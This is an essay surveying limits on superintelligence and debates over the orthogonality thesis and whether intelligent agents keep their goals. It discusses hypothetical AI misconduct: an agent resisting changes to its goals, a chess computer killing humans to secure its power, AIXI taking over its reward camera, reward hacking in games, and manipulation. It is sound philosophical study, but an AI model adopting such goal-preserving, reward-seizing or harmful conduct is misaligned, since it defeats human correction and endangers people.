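Suppose a machine has to guess a secret key of n bits and can only try one key after another. There are 2^n keys, so each extra bit doubles the work. With a million times more computing power, the machine could search keys about 20 bits longer in the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If it could previously search every 60-bit key in a day, it could now search every 80-bit key in about a day, but 100-bit keys would take nearly 3,000 years. For a problem that an algorithm can solve in about n² steps, the same increase in computing power lets the machine handle inputs 1,000 times as long. How much extra computing power helps therefore depends on whether the problem has structure that a better algorithm could use.

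In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a computer could find mathematical proofs much faster than by trying every possibility. It could find any proof of up to 1,000 bits by checking all 2^1000 strings of that length, but as Aaronson says, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation first. The general form of Gödel's question, now called P versus NP, is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all experts think not, but nobody has proved it. Even a superintelligence would therefore probably need exponential time for the hardest of these problems, but this is a well-supported conjecture, whereas its inability to solve the halting problem has been proved.

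Some writers have argued that this kind of difficulty limits how powerful AI can become. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), Keith Adams, who helped start the AI research lab FAIR, argues that computational complexity is a better guide to what AI can and cannot do than intuitions about intelligence. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of designing minds rules out sudden runaway growth in AI intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence sought, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

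In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen rejects nearly every premise of Naam's argument. One of his objections is that a problem's difficulty in the worst case is a poor guide to its difficulty in ordinary cases. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list, and no known method is fast for every list. Yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. They can handle longer lists if an approximate answer will do. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

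Naam's figure of 70% also looks wrong on his own assumptions. If the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, then that AI can do twice as much design work as the team in the same time. It can therefore build a successor more intelligent than itself, with intelligence 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Each later generation improves by less, and intelligence approaches 4. Naam is right that there is no runaway under these assumptions, but the process still ends with machines about four times as good at AI research as the team that started it. It could go further if the machines obtained better hardware, which the calculation leaves out.

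### Chaos and the length of forecasts

Extra precision does as little for forecasts of a chaotic system as extra computing power does for brute-force search. In such a system, a small error in one's knowledge of the present grows exponentially. An error of size ε grows to about εe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is a positive number that measures how chaotic the system is. If the largest error one can tolerate is E, the forecast remains useful for a time

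T = (1/λ) ln(E/ε).

An agent that measures the present a million times more accurately extends T by ln(10^6)/λ, or only about 14/λ. If errors double every two days, for example, 1/λ is 2.9 days and the agent gains about 40 days. This is 20 doubling times because a million is about 2^20, which is also why a million times more computing power corresponded to 20 bits.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits some abilities even of an agent with unlimited cognitive power. Its main example is the weather. After about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments would help a little, but quantum mechanics prevents perfect measurement, and chaos can amplify uncertainty at the scale of atoms until it affects things people can see. An agent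 may still be able to predict statistics. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos also makes people partly unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate them. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson say that nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. The mathematics limits forecasts of chaotic systems, but whether human decisions are chaotic in the relevant way is a question for neuroscience. Even if they are, manipulation may not require detailed forecasts. One commenter on the post pointed out that ordinary people are already good at manipulating each other.

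Other readers, like the one who answered Hoel, replied that a good planner chooses plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. An agent can also keep a system from becoming unpredictable. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where she can control it. A person balancing a broom on her palm couldn't predict which way it would fall if she stopped moving, but she can keep it upright for minutes by correcting each small error before it grows. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so an agent that keeps watching and correcting may be able to steer it with very little force.

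This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the agent can stay in contact with the system and that nobody is working against it. One reader noted that people with faster reactions could cancel the agent's small pushes before they grew. The same reader thought that if a machine had to keep correcting its influence over someone, a nature retreat might free that person from it.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

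In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the exact state of the universe and could calculate the whole future from it. Chaos doesn't refute him, because chaos amplifies errors in the initial state and he assumed there were none. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) found a different problem, which arises because the predictor is part of the universe it is trying to predict. This problem would remain in a universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

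Suppose someone wires a lamp to a predictor's screen so that the lamp is on if the screen shows "off" and off if it shows "on", then asks the predictor whether the lamp will be on. Whatever the screen shows will be wrong. The same problem arises for what Wolpert calls an inference device, which is roughly anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe, including instruments and memories as well as predictors. Whether a device's answer is "no" is itself a fact about the universe, but the device cannot report it correctly, because its answer would have to be the opposite of itself.

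Wolpert's later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that Laplace could not escape by building a second "demon" to answer the question that defeats the first, and an overseer to choose between them. Laplace and all his demons together count as a single device, and some question will defeat that device too.

As with Rice's theorem, each device has something it cannot infer, but it doesn't follow that there is something no device can infer. Another predictor could tell what the lamp will do by reading the first one's screen, and the first could predict the lamp too if somebody cut the wire. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect predictor without showing that a very good one would fail at anything that matters. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, which is roughly a device that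 could set up any other device and infer what it would conclude. So two superintelligences could not both have this power.

These limits help with the question of how divine omniscience differs from algorithmic prediction, which Madero (2025) raises in *The algorithm and the almighty* as algorithms get better at anticipating what people will do. She notes that algorithms estimate probabilities, whereas theologians have traditionally thought that God's knowledge is complete and does not cause what he foresees. She suggests that theologians might put less weight on factual prediction and more on moral understanding.

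But better algorithms could not close the gap in factual knowledge. A machine infers the future from imperfect measurements, and its answers are events in the world it predicts. On the traditional view, God does not need to measure or calculate anything, so chaos and incompleteness are no obstacle to him. Even God could not make the screen show the truth about the lamp while it was wired up, but he could still know which word would appear and that it would be false.

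Madero also thinks that successful prediction challenges the idea of human freedom. Theologians have long answered a similar worry about God by saying that knowing what someone will do doesn't make them do it. The same is true of a forecast kept secret. If the forecaster publishes it, people may change their behaviour in response, and some will act like the lamp.

### Ceilings and headroom

Heninger and Johnson use their ceilings to challenge the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability. One commenter on the post objected that whether such ceilings exist is a separate question from how much headroom there is. He accepted that superintelligence is not omniscience, but imagined a machine that could do whatever ten trillion unusually able people could do if they worked together at 100 times normal speed. It couldn't solve the halting problem or predict whether it will rain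 on a given day next year, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

Humans are hard to outperform by much only where they are already close to the best possible performance. This can happen because a task is easy, such as noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, or because even the best possible performance is poor, as with forecasts of next year's rain. Chess leaves more room to improve on human play. No machine can play it perfectly by searching through all the possibilities, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without playing perfectly.

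If human brains obey the physical Church–Turing thesis, the halting problem and Wolpert's theorem limit humans as much as machines, so they give humans no advantage. Aaronson makes a similar point about P versus NP in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argues that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the ones humans got from evolution. To show that a mathematical limit would protect people from a superintelligence, someone would therefore have to show that humans are already near that limit in the activities that would decide the outcome, such as persuasion, engineering or war. Theorems about computation can't show this, because they don't describe how good humans are at these activities.

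## Can any level of intelligence go with any final goal?

The limits on what an agent can compute don't determine what it will want. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence", in his narrow sense of skill at finding means to ends, can "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), and held that almost every point on it represents an agent that could exist.

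The phrase "in principle" limits his thesis to what is logically possible, rather than what anyone could build, and "more or less" allows for exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and had "an urgent desire to be stupid" might soon lose its intelligence.

### Possible, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form, that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it with great intelligence, from a strong form. The strong form is that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or handicapped, because having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. A third claim, which goes beyond both, is that every pairing of intelligence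 and goal is equally likely, so an agent's intelligence is no guide to its goals. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

Basketball shows that one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Muggsy Bogues, who is 1.60 metres tall, played 14 seasons in the NBA, so it is possible to be that short and play at the highest level. But his height was a handicap, so the counterpart of the strong form, that being short makes it no harder to reach that level, is false. Most NBA players are very tall, so the counterpart of the claim about likelihood is false too. For machines, the strong form could be true and the claim about likelihood false, because builders might avoid the goal of making paperclips even if it were as easy to give a machine as any other.

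*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test how AI models behave, conflates these claims. It reports data that appear to challenge "the reality of the orthogonality thesis", on the grounds that systems gain common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. The data may be good evidence about likelihood, but no number of sensible models could refute the weak form of the thesis, which requires only one possible agent for each goal.

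### Beliefs and desires

Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. David Hume thought that no belief, even one about what is good, can move anyone to act without some desire. One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that enough intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, perhaps about moral truth, and that these beliefs would lead to certain motives. If Hume was right, the beliefs would not produce those motives by themselves.

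Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three kinds of agent, any of which, if possible, would save the thesis even if Hume is wrong. The first has standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. The second is extremely intelligent but never acquires the motivating beliefs. The third is so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these agents is possible, and someone who thinks that every sufficiently intelligent mind must see and obey the moral truth will deny that any of them is.

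Even if Hume is right that no belief can create a desire, intelligence and goals could be linked in another way, because an agent may need certain desires to become intelligent. Curiosity is an obvious candidate, since a machine that cared only about paperclips might never study electromagnetism. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent paperclip maximiser would do research because research leads to more paperclips, and that the machine can see this as well as a human critic can. This reply is convincing for an agent that already understands a good deal, but less so for a beginner, which doesn't know which facts will turn out to be useful.

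*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection. It argues that separating intelligence from values completely is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and "what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish". This describes how animals became intelligent, and machines may become intelligent in some other way. But it is the right kind of objection because, as the philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities.

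### Paperclips for pay

Suppose that aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. Yudkowsky observes that this would pose no special intellectual challenge. People would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and then look for a plan that produces a lot. Neither task depends on why they want the paperclips. So a mind that can make paperclips for pay already has the planning skill to make them for their own sake, and an agent with the same skill could want the paperclips instead of the money.

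This is the best argument for the strong form, but the paid worker doesn't have to go on valuing paperclips, because the money gives her a reason to keep working. An unpaid agent that learns and rewrites itself has to preserve its goal through every change. Yudkowsky accepts that if this were especially hard for some goals, it would count against the thesis, which he intends as an empirical claim, not one that is true by definition.

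He argues that an agent would try to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become kind, because it would then make fewer paperclips. But an agent could still fail to keep its goals. Gandhi can refuse a pill when he knows what it does, but he may not notice his character changing slowly over thirty years.

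Yudkowsky reports a doubt of this sort from Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Christiano sees a significant probability that only some feasible goals would be stable in powerful agents, though this isn't his leading hypothesis. For instance, goals defined directly in terms of sense data might survive because an agent could check them more easily when it retrained itself. Kindness to humans might not survive, so it could be bad news if the strong form is false.

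Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one has a given property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this argument is "exceptionally generic". The same reasoning would support the claim that some program a million bits long solves the halting problem, but no program does. A huge number of designs makes it likely that some design has a property only if nothing rules the property out, and the dispute is about whether anything rules out a brilliant paperclip maximiser.

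### An agent defined for any reward

AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, comes closest to a proof. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as acting in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As it gains experience, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It always follows the policy π that maximises

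Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

where the sum is over environments ν, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in ν. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousand times less.

This formula does not depend on what the reward is for. Someone could reward the agent for paperclips, cured patients or correct digits of pi without changing its definition. In a draft of his paper, Armstrong wrote that the orthogonality thesis seems "trivially true" for ideal agents like this. The definition works like a model in logic, where an example that satisfies a set of statements shows that they are consistent. If AIXI counts as intelligent, an intelligent agent can work for a paperclip reward without contradiction.

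However, AIXI earns the most reward only on average across environments, using its own weights, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that these weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and that an unlucky choice can make AIXI perform very badly. In one of their examples, AIXI begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. It sticks to the routine as long as it expects to earn more than a tiny reward that way, so it never learns that this belief is false. Armstrong therefore goes too far when he calls AIXI "the theoretically best agent there is" among reward maximisers. But this flaw doesn't support the view that only good goals can go with great intelligence, since it can affect AIXI whatever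 the reward is for.

AIXI's dependence on reward is a bigger problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that the standard version covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. If a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI a reward for each one, AIXI has no preference between making paperclips and taking over the camera to get the same reward. One could say that every AIXI has the same final goal, which is to get reward, and that paperclips and cured patients are only means to it, so AIXI is an odd example of how much final goals can vary. Wyeth and Hutter fix much of this by extending the definition to any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and perceptions, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for each one. These agents differ in their final goals, although what they value is still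 a pattern in their own history rather than paperclips themselves.

None of this shows that anyone could build such an agent. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains it, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Later researchers have extended the theory to deal with this. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which does better than any other agent limited to a program of l bits and t steps per cycle, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. For l = 1,000, which is only 125 characters of text, it would take about 10^301 times as long as the agents it outperforms.

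Armstrong tries to argue from ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. In it, an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If it succeeded, a real agent with that goal would indeed be possible, but even a perfect designer can succeed only if a workable design exists, which is what a doubter denies. Yudkowsky puts the point better when he writes that there is no known reason why ideal happiness maximisers should have practical versions while ideal paperclip maximisers have none. This is a good reason to doubt that nice goals are special in this way, though it is not a proof.

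### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong also argues that if there were a goal G that no highly intelligent agent in our world could have, several "extraordinarily strong claims" would have to be true. A human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G would also fail to do so. No pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce an intelligent agent with goal G.

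The consequences Armstrong lists for denying the thesis are less damaging than they look, because he says himself that they all follow from the first, that no highly intelligent agent with goal G can exist. An item on the list counts against the denier only if there is independent reason to think it false. One could draw up the same list for perpetual motion machines, and physicists accept that no society could build one, however badly it wanted to. Armstrong's best case is the society that wants to achieve G. Whole nations have organised themselves around building tombs and conquering their neighbours, so it is hard to believe that a determined nation couldn't make paperclips competently.

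Its citizens might do it for money or out of fear, which would make paperclips only an instrumental goal for them. Armstrong's definition of a goal is loose enough to include this case, since he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Someone with a stricter definition won't be convinced.

In the draft, Armstrong added that "we can assume" the thesis until someone names such a G and gives strong arguments for it. He left this step out of the published paper. The assumption is a sensible default, but a lack of counterexamples doesn't prove the thesis.

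His argument about Oracles is stronger because it describes how to make the agent. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions, including questions about the consequences of an action. If someone connected an Oracle to an AI of human-level intelligence whose goal is G, the second AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best serves G. The two together would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, or that an Oracle would stop predicting well when someone used it for the wrong purpose.

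The human-level AI might not think of the best options, so it would have to ask the Oracle for plans as well as predictions. Someone who believes that all superintelligences are good can therefore still argue that the Oracle would refuse to plan anything wicked. But this argument assumes that every system capable of such planning has a will of its own, which is a strong assumption about a machine that answers questions.

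### "All" and "most"

Armstrong considers two rivals to the orthogonality thesis. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. He argues mainly against Convergence. Designers who wanted a machine with goal G would do everything they could to stop its goals from drifting, but Convergence implies that they would fail even if they foresaw the drift. He also asks why failed attempts should all end in the same few goals, when mistakes could just as well lead to many different ones.

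A critic can object that this refutes only an overly strong claim. An optimist may think that most superintelligences would be kind, without thinking that all would be, because most developers want kind machines or because the easiest way to build an intelligent machine is to copy a human mind. If 99 out of 100 superintelligences cared about people and the other one cared about paperclips, convergence would be false and the weak form of the orthogonality thesis might well be true, but a superintelligence picked at random would still have a 99% chance of being kind.

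The objection doesn't refute the weak form, because this optimist accepts it. But it does show that Armstrong needs to refute Incompleteness, not Convergence, to defend the weak form. He concedes that his argument works less well against Incompleteness, since it is more plausible that a superintelligence couldn't have some types of goal.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses Armstrong's paper to argue that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous, and his wording encourages this. He defends the thesis that, for agents humans could build, high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This may mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that intelligent agents' goals are spread evenly over the possibilities. His arguments support only the first reading. He also concludes that we "cannot rely on the agent being moral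 just because it is superintelligent". That follows if relying on something requires a guarantee, but people rely on bridges because they know that bridges seldom collapse. The paper doesn't estimate how often superintelligences would turn out badly.

### Goals that are hard to have

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals concern the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient could be highly intelligent only briefly, because it would use its intelligence to make itself less intelligent. It is also hard to see how such an agent could have become highly intelligent in the first place. The same applies to an agent that wanted to impress people who wanted it to be less efficient.

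He also excludes goals that are too complicated for the agent. An agent could hardly act on a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check what it was. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that exceptions like these defeat a strict reading of the thesis, because they exclude indefinitely large regions of possible goals. It also notes that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in his 2012 paper but dropped the word from his 2014 book.

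An agent with m bits of memory can represent at most 2^m different goals, and there are infinitely many goals, so any single agent is too small for nearly all of them. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that there be a suitable agent for each goal, not one agent that could have every goal. For a more complicated goal, one can imagine an agent with more memory, up to the limit set by the matter in the universe. The goals that worry people are also mostly simple, and memory limits would rule out complicated values long before they ruled out a simple goal such as maximizing the number of paperclips.

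Yudkowsky's example of a contradictory goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do for any amount of money. Armstrong replies in effect that an agent can still have a goal like this. It could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic, for example, and mathematicians have occasionally attempted something equivalent. He is right that an agent can pursue a goal it can't achieve. People, some of them very clever, spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it was impossible.

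A few goals, however, are impossible to have. One of Yudkowsky's examples is making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. If this means having paperclips as a final goal without valuing them, the definition of a final goal rules it out.

### Training with different rewards

The best evidence from machines that people have built comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and gradually does more of what earned them. Dung sees an analogue of the orthogonality thesis here, since engineers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function. Systems that play video games often find ways to score points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Getting better at collecting points doesn't lead them to reject this behaviour as a waste of time.

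Dung adds that the reward must not be too sparse. Suppose a system has to make 40 choices between left and right, and gets a reward only if all 40 are correct. If it starts by guessing, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A goal like filling the galaxy with paperclips has the same problem on a larger scale. Trainers would have to reward something the agent could achieve sooner, such as making paperclips this week, and the agent might end up wanting something else that was correlated with it. So even if trainers can choose any reward, it doesn't follow that they can choose any final goal. Dung gets from rewards to goals by using an undemanding notion of a goal, as a pattern in a system's behaviour.

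Skill at a video game is also far from superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could each produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. A system trained only on a racing game has no need to learn chemistry. If broad ability requires rewards for many different tasks, then training a machine to be broadly capable would indirectly restrict its goals. But a single reward for making paperclips might be enough in a complex enough world, because making enormous numbers of them would require chemistry, mining, trade and a good understanding of people.

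Today's AI systems don't settle this. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train the leading systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, with reinforcement learning as an important addition. The systems' broad abilities therefore don't show what reinforcement learning could achieve with an arbitrary reward. Dung mentions the view that a system trained only by supervised learning, that is, on examples with correct answers, can't have goals. If that is right, his analogue doesn't apply to such systems.

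### No guarantee

The weak form can be proved for ideal agents with a wide range of utility functions. For real agents, it is well supported but unproved, since someone might still discover that broad ability requires particular goals. The strong form is less certain because it also depends on how agents learn and whether their goals last. None of these arguments supports the claim that every pairing of intelligence level and final goal is equally likely.

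*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) limits the thesis to the claim that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals", whether human welfare, the objective moral good or an aversion to power. This could be true whether nearly all superintelligences were kind or nearly all were dreadful. Armstrong said in his draft that he was writing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. His paper met the standard he set for its success, which was to force people who think so to offer positive arguments instead of treating their view as the default.

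## Do these arguments use one notion of intelligence?

In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means skill at finding means to ends. In the definition of superintelligence, it covers nearly everything a human mind can do. Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI runs these two senses together. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
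2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon call premise 1 the singularity claim and premise 2 the orthogonality thesis. They think the first is true of general intelligence and the second is true of instrumental intelligence. That makes the argument invalid, like "A feather is light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", which uses "light" in two senses. Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would repair the logic, but they think one of the premises would then be false.

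### One sense for both premises

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. A woman brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend her life, and stop counting. An intellect far better than hers at nearly everything should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon therefore think the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible.

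Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at pursuing its goal, but nobody is afraid of it, because it considers only moves on the board. Müller and Cannon discuss a story by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about a chess computer that becomes dangerous. The computer realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to reach its goal.

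To notice its own off switch, a chess computer has to consider more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon count this ability to reframe a problem as part of general intelligence. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view enough to notice its off switch would stop before considering whether its goal was worth pursuing.

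The ambiguity need not defeat the argument, because a defender can use the general sense of intelligence throughout. The orthogonality thesis would then say that a mind with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to question its goals, could still have more or less any final goal. This removes the equivocation, but the restated thesis is disputed, and the argument still needs evidence about how likely bad goals are.

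### Four ways to keep a strange goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a highly intelligent agent might go on making paperclips: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They object that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that an intelligent agent can do these things, and the orthogonality thesis requires that some possible agents don't. The human example doesn't rule out such agents, just as the fact that some clever people give up gambling doesn't show that all clever gamblers do.

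In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström goes through the same list. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because humans can. He also rules out an agent that revises its goals without acting on them, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, but he admits that it would be "extrapolating wildly" to infer that a more intelligent machine would do it even more.

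His main defence concerns the agent that reflects on its goal and doesn't revise it, and it resembles Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill. A paperclip maximiser can compare its goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems, only by how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. Dung similarly replies that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and still have no motive to change its goal, because a change would probably give it less of what it currently wants.

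Müller and Cannon try to show how odd such an agent would be by imagining "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. The program is supposed to be able to have the thought that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

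Häggström then claims that, for a machine that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would lead to fewer wins, and that this is false if everything else is equal. This account of meaning is doubtful, because a machine that understood English would know that people don't use such words only to talk about Go. Häggström's better reply is that the machine could agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and not care.

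It is harder to say whether the machine could also recognise that killing everyone was objectively wrong and not care. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, and people who think moral truth would motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent deny this.

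### Why people change their goals

People often change their final goals, which is puzzling if reflection gives an agent no reason to do so. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But religion and politics would then only be means to staying alive, which is hard to reconcile with people dying on hunger strike. Dung also suggests that many AI systems get their final goals from training instead of reasoning, and that humans may be different.

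Häggström thinks that people try out new goals because they don't clearly know what they want, whereas the paperclip maximiser does. He says the nearest human equivalent to its single-mindedness may be a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

Häggström's explanation works for a machine with one definite goal. But Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict and they have to decide which matters more. A machine with the goals of making paperclips and keeping its promises could face the same choice, and its existing goals might not determine the answer. We can't predict from Häggström's argument which goals such a machine would end up with. It might become more trustworthy, or it might drop the goal of keeping its promises. Whether training tends to produce machines with one clear final goal or several competing ones is an empirical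 question.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a very strong version of the argument for keeping goals, in which an agent that cares only about maximising some function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function. Another of Häggström's examples shows that "never" is too strong. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser obeys, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across if it refuses. The maximiser gives up its goal because it can expect more paperclips that way.

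In this case, the maximiser still decides according to its original goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, have a more radical objection. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it. If he presses it, he is means-rational, however bad his end is.

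People who expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, whatever they are, rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep any goal. While the agent has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and once it gives the goal up, it no longer has any reason to take the means to it.

One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she abandons this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never turns down cake while she has the goal of eating it.

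A natural reply is that she is irrational on Monday night, when she still has the goal and decides to get rid of it. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic makes this point with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She decides not to press it. According to the critic, people are means-irrational when they fail to take a necessary means to their goal, and Marian can't finish the wall unless she keeps wanting to. So she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, even though she wouldn't finish the wall until the next day.

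Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this kind of objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. They argue that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure happens.

This reasoning would also excuse choices that are plainly irrational. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to inherit his house, and knows that she will get it only if he signs a will. If he doesn't sign, he will be dead and have no goals by the time the house goes to somebody else. He will never fail at a goal while he still has it, so by this reasoning it isn't irrational for him to leave the will unsigned. But it is irrational, because his goal is about who gets the house, not only about what happens while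 he still cares.

Some goals do depend on the person continuing to have them. Someone who wants to see a film on Friday doesn't need to make sure she will still want to see it then. Southan, Ward and Semler are right about goals like this. Ronya's goal sounds like one of them, which may be why her case is persuasive.

A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and let U_t measure how good a state is by the standards the agent has at that time. An agent choosing now, at time 0, could rate its plans by

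Σ U_0(s_t),

which judges the whole future by its present standards. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, or can switch to baking cakes after the first day. By its present standards, the first plan is worth 1,000 and the second only 100, so it will keep its goal. Alternatively, an agent could rate its plans by Σ U_t(s_t), which judges each moment by the standards it will have at that moment. As another participant on LessWrong pointed out, such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

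Southan replied to the critics on LessWrong that the argument assumes neither rule. In his view, abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything, even though it need not satisfy anything. An agent that counted only failures at goals it had at the time would count none for Ronya, whether she kept her goal or dropped it. It would be indifferent between the two, and could easily abandon a long job halfway through. People who want machines to finish long jobs therefore have a reason to build agents that judge the future by their own present standards.

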